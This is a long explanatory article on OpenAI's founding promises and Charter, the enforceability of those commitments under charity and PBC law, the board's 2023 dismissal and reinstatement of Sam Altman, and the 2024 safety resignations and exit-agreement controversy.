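# OpenAI's Charter, Its Restructuring and Insiders' Accusations of Mission Betrayal

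## What OpenAI promised and who could enforce it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and other engineers and researchers founded it as a charity in December 2015. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025 that arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Investors valued the business at $852 billion in March 2026.

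Former directors, researchers and policy staff have accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. They have mostly quoted OpenAI's own words, which come from documents with very different legal weight: a blog post, a certificate of incorporation, a short statement of principles called the Charter, and the paperwork of the for-profit arm. These documents are easy to confuse, and some of the best-known phrases are not in the one where a reader would expect them.

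### The founding announcement and the certificate

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11, 2015, in a short post signed by Brockman and Sutskever. Their goal was to steer AI development toward the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote that, as a nonprofit, OpenAI would try to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its concrete commitments were modest. OpenAI would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Donors had committed $1 billion, most of which the founders did not expect to spend for years. The nonprofit in fact raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees.

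OpenAI had been legally founded three days before the post, when its incorporator filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity had to file with California's attorney general because it operated there, includes a copy. Article Third limits the corporation to charitable and educational purposes, with the specific purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology "will benefit the public", and the corporation will "seek to" release it as open source "when applicable". Nobody may run the corporation for private gain. The certificate mentions neither AGI (artificial general intelligence) nor safety.

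Article Fifth matters more in court. It irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to those purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to government.

The mission sentence that accusers usually quote, that OpenAI exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", was a later addition to OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. Not for Private Gain cites it from an amended certificate filed in April 2020, two years after OpenAI used nearly the same words in its Charter. It is the only line of the Charter that became legally binding.

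Under the bylaws filed with the same form, OpenAI's directors were its only voting members. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can have voting members, as a club does. The directors elected and removed one another, with or without cause, so no outside body could vote them out. They alone voted on changes to the bylaws.

### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. It defined AGI there as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else reach a good outcome. The Charter's principles cover the distribution of benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation.

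On benefits, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. It also said, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf, and the beneficiary can usually sue over a breach. Humanity can't sue, so the phrase uses a legal term without the usual means of enforcing it.

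The safety section contains the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote that it worried about the last stage of AGI development turning into a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

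Suppose OpenAI's leaders respect a rival laboratory's approach to safety and put its chance of building AGI within two years at 55%. On its face the clause applies, and OpenAI should offer to help. At 45%, the clause typically would not apply. But the Charter doesn't say who makes the estimate, who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, or when either judgment must be made. The words "typical" and "might" make even the threshold only an example, and OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Managers who did not want to stop competing could always say that no rival qualified. Still, "we commit" is strong language for a laboratory to use about abandoning its main project, and OpenAI repeated the substance of the commitment a year later, when it had investors to consider.

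Defenders of the company can quote the Charter too. Its section on technical leadership says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and they can cite this passage when OpenAI is accused of racing. The section on cooperation says OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time, which reverses part of the 2015 announcement. Critics who complain that OpenAI stopped sharing its research can therefore cite the 2015 blog post, but the Charter mostly supports OpenAI on this point.

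### The capped-profit company

By 2019 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced in March that most employees would move to a new company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and staff could hold stakes. Their returns would be capped at an agreed multiple of the money they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors.

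Under a cap of 100 times the investment, an investor who puts in $10 million keeps all returns up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit gets everything above that. If the stake returns $1.5 billion, the nonprofit gets $500 million. If it returns $900 million, or 90 times the investment, the nonprofit gets nothing from that stake. In general, for an investment *I*, a cap multiple *c* and a total return *R*, the investor receives the smaller of *R* and *c* × *I*, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

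TechCrunch used the same $10 million example on the day of the announcement and said it was understandable that people thought the limit existed "in name only". It suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved much the same. OpenAI reasoned that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees. That is probably the right way to read the cap, since it would matter enormously if one company collected a sizeable part of the world's income, even though it has almost no effect at a company that only does very well.

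Later investors got different terms. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology that July, was not part of the 100-times round. An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, reports that OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, and that in 2021 Altman put it in "single digits". At any single-digit multiple, returns on the same $10 million would be capped below $100 million.

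Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about payouts. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Not for Private Gain quotes a 2019 comment in which Brockman explained why OpenAI had not simply become a public benefit corporation. He said it had needed to write its own rules to establish a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit.

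The wording was still in use in 2023, in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* of Aestas, LLC, a company whose members held interests in OpenAI's business. The agreement opens with a notice that the mission and the Charter's principles take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit, and that the company may never make one. This is the best evidence that the Charter had become a term of the deal for the people who signed.

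Other OpenAI statements from 2019 resemble promises but fall short of them. In the March announcement, OpenAI wrote that "today" it could create the most value by working on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after building safe AGI. By late 2026 its products were bringing in about $50 billion a year, but OpenAI had stated only a current belief and a hope, neither of which committed it to anything. Brockman went a little further when he told Fortune that OpenAI would refuse to license its technology if doing so went against the mission, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it did.

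### What Altman told the Senate

Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, presented this arrangement to lawmakers in May 2023 as an unusual structure that kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. He described these safeguards:

- The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity.
- The nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business, which was subject to profit caps.
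- Each director had to perform their fiduciary duties in furtherance of the mission, and the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.
- A majority of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.
- Binding legal commitments limited the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept all the residual value.
- OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern.

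Critics later relied heavily on this list because it came from the chief executive, who presented the structure as a reason to trust the company. But Altman was describing the existing arrangement, and he did not promise the senators that OpenAI would keep it. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) made the case for a new structure, under a plan that would have ended nonprofit control.

### Law, contract or public statement

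| Promise | Where OpenAI made it | Legal status | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from the need for financial return; shared patents | 2015 announcement | Public statement | Nobody directly, though a donor or an attorney general could use it as evidence of what the gifts were for |
| Charitable purpose, no private gain, dedicated assets | Certificate of incorporation | Law | The attorneys general of Delaware and California; the nonprofit's directors |
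| Duty to humanity; stop-and-assist clause | Charter | Public statement, which later company agreements put ahead of profit | The nonprofit's board, by giving orders; in court, probably nobody before October 2025 |
| Nonprofit control of the business | Company agreements from 2019 | Contract, with charity law behind it | The nonprofit's board; the attorneys general, through their power over the charity |
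| Profit cap | Agreements with each investor | Contract | The nonprofit, which stood to receive the excess; the attorneys general, if the nonprofit gave its share away too cheaply |
| Safeguards in the 2023 testimony | Statement to Congress | Public description of existing law and contracts | Nobody, as a promise about the future |

Investors barely appear in the last column. They could sue for returns they had earned below the cap, but they had no reason to enforce the cap itself. The clause putting the Charter first mainly protected OpenAI from investors, who had agreed in writing that OpenAI could delay a profitable product for safety's sake. The clause gave them no obvious way to complain that OpenAI had rushed a product out.

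The stop-and-assist clause depended on that shield. Directors of an ordinary company who gave their best work to a competitor would expect shareholders to sue. Not for Private Gain cites Altman's remark that one benefit of nonprofit control is the freedom to stop competing and assist another organisation. The structure allowed OpenAI to keep its promise lawfully, but that did not make it unlawful to break the promise.

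The Charter gained more legal force in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement about OpenAI's restructuring, the new PBC must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out the mission. The coalition's later letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2026), treats this as a requirement to adopt those principles. A company lawyer could answer that the agreement only requires the PBC to publish them. Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so nobody else can ask a court to decide which reading is right. The same letter called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the stop-and-assist clause and to explain how it had prepared to carry it out.

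### Why employees and the public cannot usually sue

A person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, and this usually requires having personally suffered a harm. A shareholder who loses money through a director's disloyalty meets that requirement, as does a worker whose employer withholds wages. Standing is less clear for a charity's beneficiaries. Brody explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that a nonprofit serves an indefinite class of people, and that in every American state the attorney general oversees charitable trusts and those who run them, a role inherited from English law. If every beneficiary could sue, a charity with a broad mission could be sued by anyone who disagreed with how it pursued that mission. For OpenAI, that could mean anyone in the world, because its intended beneficiaries are all of humanity.

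Delaware's leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the state's attorney general and members of the Kirby family sued a family foundation and its directors. In the passages that *Not for Private Gain* quotes, the Delaware Supreme Court gave the attorney general the job of protecting a charity's beneficiaries. It also held that an action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals exceeds the corporation's legal powers, and that if the threat is clear, approval by directors with no personal interest in the transaction does not make the transaction valid. California's attorney general has a similar power over charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere, so both attorneys general had a say over OpenAI.

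Attorneys general sometimes use this power on a large scale. In 2002, when a charitable trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale. The court found that even a premium price for control would not make up for what the trust was losing. Under California decisions that the letter also cites, a charity may put its assets to a new use only if that use fits the purpose for which it received them, however desirable the use may be in itself. A charity set up to make AGI go well therefore cannot answer a complaint by pointing to its good work in health care.

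OpenAI's employees had more information than any attorney general but almost none of an attorney general's power to enforce the company's promises. Their legal rights concerned their own pay, equity and treatment. The papers they had signed put the Charter first, which limited what they could claim but gave them no right to enforce it. To hold OpenAI to the Charter, they could only try to persuade managers, resign, go public, write to an attorney general or offer a court an amicus brief (a filing by someone who is not a party to the case).

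Donors have only slightly more power than employees to enforce a charity's promises. Once a gift is complete, the money belongs to the charity, and a donor who challenges its use generally has to show that the gift carried enforceable conditions. Musk argued that his early donations did, and his lawsuit reached trial in 2026. A director of the charity can usually sue on its behalf, and courts occasionally hear people with a special interest in a charity that the general public lacks. Everyone else must rely on an elected or appointed official who has many other charities to supervise and whom nobody can ordinarily force to act.

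### A charity's director and a PBC's director

A board might have a profitable AI model ready for release while its safety staff want three more months of testing. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a director of an ordinary Delaware company owes duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, so the lost revenue is clearly that director's concern. The *Oberly* judges wrote that a charity's director has "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". That director should consider revenue only so far as it serves the mission, and should choose the delay if it serves the mission better.

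A PBC's director stands somewhere between them. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board could have done its duty whether it released the model or held it back, as long as it had really weighed all three.

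The two forms differ even more in who can object. Under the 2018 text of the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors*, the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, that stake is worth roughly $17 billion. If the company lists on a stock exchange, as it plans to, the threshold falls to shares worth $2 million, so many more shareholders could sue. An attorney general's power over charities does not automatically extend to a PBC.

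Disclosure requirements are also weak. A PBC must report on its public benefit every two years, but under the Delaware Code it has to make the report public only if its own certificate or bylaws require it.

OpenAI's PBC departs from these defaults in ways the attorneys general negotiated. The most important change for the imaginary board above is a provision, recorded by the California Attorney General, that on safety and security issues directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

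### Visible and actionable

Arguments about OpenAI tend to confuse two questions: whether outsiders can see a gap between the company's written commitments and its conduct, and whether anyone has the legal power to do something about it. In a 2018 interview quoted in Not for Private Gain, Altman said of the Charter that "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable". Publishing the Charter gave people something to measure the company against, but it did not give them legal standing to enforce it.

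OpenAI's documents vary in how specific and how enforceable they are. The certificate is the most legally enforceable but among the vaguest, since honest people can disagree about whether a given product helps AGI benefit all of humanity. The Charter is more specific, which makes it easier to quote against the company, but it had the weakest enforcement. The profit cap was precise and binding. Its removal in the 2025 restructuring was easy to see, but the people who might have objected on humanity's behalf were the nonprofit's board, which approved the change, and the attorneys general, who decided not to oppose it.

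The stop-and-assist clause is hard for outsiders to monitor or enforce. To detect a breach, they would need to know how close a rival was to AGI and what OpenAI's leaders privately thought of that rival's values, and a laboratory has good reasons to keep both secret. The nonprofit's directors were best placed to know, and only they could act without first asking a court or an attorney general, because the bylaws gave them all of the corporation's powers.

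## The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The directors used those powers on November 17, 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. He returned as chief executive five days later.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, shrinking the board from nine members to six. The remaining directors were Altman, Brockman (the chairman), Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. The departures had lowered that majority from five votes to four.

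*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the papers dismissing Altman on November 16. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Altman was told minutes before the public. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $13 billion in the business, got about one minute's notice.

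OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors also cited the mission and their responsibility to preserve the Charter's principles, but gave no examples of what Altman had done. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman but hoped to keep as an employee, quit within hours.

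Over the weekend the directors considered a merger with Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI leaders, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described the talks under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to the cooperation described in the stop-and-assist clause, though the clause was about a rival close to building AGI, and the directors were dealing with the loss of their chief executive.

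On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Almost all the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. On November 21 the directors decided to rehire Altman, and by November 22 he was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at that point. OpenAI told its staff that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer.

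### Complaints about candour

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

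Toner and McCauley testified by video at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), Toner said the cause was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single event. Her most vivid example, in the Daily Journal's account, was that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, remembered the board's "extreme concern" about it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness.

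The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley described repeated crises, which she traced to Altman's behaviour, and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". One dispute was about Toner's board seat, after she published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman then misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner gone. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported removing Toner.

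These complaints matter more at a charity that controls a company, because its part-time directors know mostly what executives tell them. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider, and expressed regret for "the misunderstandings".

### Complaints about safety

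There were fewer complaints about safety than about candour, and the two overlapped. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo. The directors had also been worried about the deployment of GPT-4 in India.

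Neither episode shows that a model was dangerous. The GPT-4 Turbo complaint is that Altman misdescribed a safety procedure, which a board could reasonably treat as serious however safe the model was. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, said at the trial that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model proved safe. He was assuming the facts as Musk's lawyer described them.

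The evidence for these claims was weaker than the memo suggested. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review, or whether Altman had opposed the review. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. She was also his source for the claim that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She was relaying a conversation with another executive, and Sutskever said it "didn't occur" to him to check with that person. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts had changed his view.

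Murati had firsthand knowledge, and she largely stood by her complaints under oath. She said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. Her evidence supported the directors' charges more than any other witness's did, but she said she had wanted him to stay. She also called her concerns "completely management related," so she did not see them as safety complaints.

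### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

The directors had the power to choose who ran OpenAI but couldn't prevent employees from leaving. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed the letter. They also appealed to the mission, writing that the board's conduct had "undermined our mission and company".

Hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft made the threat believable by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. By November 18, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing the paperwork for a new company to house Altman's team, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring the team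 over, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he was trying to keep the staff from scattering to competitors. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors and gave Altman far more leverage.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* points out that employees' chance to sell billions of dollars in equity depended on the outcome. Thrive and other investors reportedly pressed for Altman's return. They had no vote, but OpenAI needed much more capital, which they could help provide.

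Some of the 750 people who signed had reasons other than confidence in Altman or protecting their shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected less concern for safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed and had not been worried about losing his equity.

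The directors made their own position worse. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and he later called the process "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience. The directors gave staff one vague sentence of explanation, though employees were losing their chief executive and perhaps their savings. Murati was best placed to explain the decision but would not do so. Toner said Murati wanted the board to make the decision legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief, and failed to see that her own support would have made it legitimate. Murati said she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would collapse. These accounts are compatible, and if both are right, the directors' plan depended on Murati defending a decision she had never agreed to defend.

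Altman and Nadella then discussed who should replace the directors. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in 2024. According to GeekWire, he added that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. That may be true, but the board had just given way over its chief executive and was in a poor position to refuse its largest investor.

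### The 2024 review

Altman accepted an investigation as part of the deal, which also brought Taylor and Summers onto the board. In December 2023 the two hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the investigators' report, as OODAloop (2024) noted.

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It faulted the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that the board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman back his seat, elected three more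 directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

WilmerHale's finding in Altman's favour, that his conduct did not require dismissal, is narrower than it sounds. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive but rarely have to, and WilmerHale agreed that this board could. It also found that the November 17 statement accurately described the board's reasons, which means the directors really had lost trust in Altman's candour. That doesn't establish whether they were right to lose it, and the published summary doesn't go through the incidents one by one. The finding on safety fits the board's statement and Murati's description of her concerns. It is harder to reconcile with the testimony about the safety review, unless WilmerHale treated that episode as a matter of candour, which it may have done.

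### Was nonprofit control real?

There is a good case that the charity did control OpenAI. Four directors, three of whom owned none of the company, dismissed the head of a business worth about $80 billion, and no shareholder could vote to stop them. Altman's return left the charity with the same powers on November 22 as it had on November 17. His return also went through the charity's legal procedures, since Taylor testified that the outgoing board had formally appointed the new one.

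Others conclude that those powers were useless against staff and investors. Lawfare, a site about law and security, published an argument that the nonprofit board model had failed at OpenAI and that companies must better shield such boards from the profit motive. According to Board Agenda, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita concluded that good corporate governance can help for a while, but governments will have to take on AI safety themselves.

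The directors could have held out, so "useless" goes a little too far. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her position was legally arguable, because her duty was to the charity's purpose. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

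If OpenAI's staff had left, largely the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, without the Charter or a charity overseeing them. The threat to leave worked partly because this gave the directors, who took the mission seriously, a reason to give in. Toner said that Microsoft's offer had changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission.

One episode can't show how a better-prepared board would have done. If the directors had published their evidence, or secured Murati's public support first, fewer people might have signed the letter. But Microsoft would still have had jobs to offer, and employees would still have had shares to sell. OpenAI's founding documents allowed the board to dismiss a chief executive but gave it no means of making hundreds of well-paid, highly employable people accept the decision.

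### Investors press for a new structure

Investors treated the charity's control of OpenAI as more than a formality. After the dismissal, according to Obsolete, they reportedly began demanding that OpenAI end that control, and they attached deadlines to their money. Investors in a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could reclaim their funds with 10% interest if OpenAI had not converted by October 2026. In a $40 billion round the following year, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it missed a deadline at the end of 2025.

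Fear of another dismissal was probably only one motive for the restructuring. The profit cap gave investors a reason to want a new structure regardless of who ran the company, and Taylor testified that the structure OpenAI eventually adopted could attract a broader range of investment. Still, the firing had reminded investors that directors who owed them no duty could endanger their stakes over a weekend.

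The deadlines also put pressure on officials who had not agreed to them. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, called the schedule "very aggressive" and pointed out that attorneys general have no deadline for reviewing such a deal. If OpenAI's directors kept the charity in control, the company could now lose up to $20 billion from a single funding round, a loss their predecessors had not faced in November 2023.

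## The safety resignations and exit agreements of 2024

Sutskever never returned to work after the failed attempt to remove Altman, though he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. His absence left the Superalignment team with only one of its two leaders, Jan Leike. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Leike resigned within days of Sutskever and publicly explained why. More safety staff left over the following months. Many of their complaints concerned facts that outsiders could in principle check, such as how much computing power a team had received or the terms of a contract.

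### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised the new effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which for AI companies mostly means access to specialised chips. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that this share could have been worth more than $1 billion, in an article quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*.

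OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 over four years, but never said how fast it would deliver it. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team said the researchers did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured $5 billion worth of compute, the pledge would have come to $1 billion, or $250 million a year at an even pace. If OpenAI left most of it to the end, the work might get only $50 million to $100 million in each of the first three years and at least $700 million in the last. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence, not to the team itself, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted some work done elsewhere in the company.

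About six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

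A share of 1% or 2% in the first year doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because it fits the slowest schedule Kahn's source described. OpenAI also disbanded the team only ten months into the four-year period. But if managers had meant to deliver most of the compute later, Murati could have told Leike that when he complained. According to the New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which is fairly damning if she said it. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, though OpenAI could have answered them by publishing its own figures. It did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

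The sources disagree about when the shortage began. Five of them told Kahn that it grew worse after November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's quarrel with Altman can't have caused it.

Leike himself was less precise about numbers, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, by contrast, said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

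Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. This view is defensible, and some researchers outside OpenAI share it, but it does not explain what happened to the 20%. The team had numbered about 25, and OpenAI moved its remaining members to other groups.

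### What departing employees had to sign

Many of the people who spoke to Kahn would not give their names because they feared losing equity. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity that vested, or became theirs, on a fixed schedule. Employees thought of vested equity much like salary they had already received.

When they resigned, OpenAI sent them a general release and separation agreement that included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox's first report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the ban lasted for life. Former employees could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

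Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign exit agreements, but OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned. Under its separation letter, they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within the seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, got an email warning that failure to sign "could impact your equity".

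One man refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat. He would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets current and former employees sell their shares. Without them, he might have had to wait many years to turn his equity into money.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that he had signed his exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". People in his position could not publicly explain why they were silent, so outsiders could not tell a satisfied former employee from a frustrated one.

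### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued the equity at about $2 million. In an online thread started by simeon_c, a user of the forum LessWrong, he said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

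Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. By refusing the exit papers, he had only avoided new obligations. AI companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but a ban on criticism also covers opinions and facts that are not secret.

Kokotajlo also told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an online post about a later departure, the exit terms became public only because Kokotajlo refused them and then gave Vox the details.

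### What Altman said he knew

Vox published its first report on May 17, 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

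Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. The company that held employees' equity had founding papers, dated April 10, 2023, under which departing employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The papers also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and to decide who could sell in a tender offer. Altman's signature appeared three times on the signature page.

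A source close to the company complained to Vox that documents meant to put the mission first had instead given OpenAI several ways to punish critics. The description fits Aestas's 2023 agreement, which opens by ranking the Charter's principles above profit.

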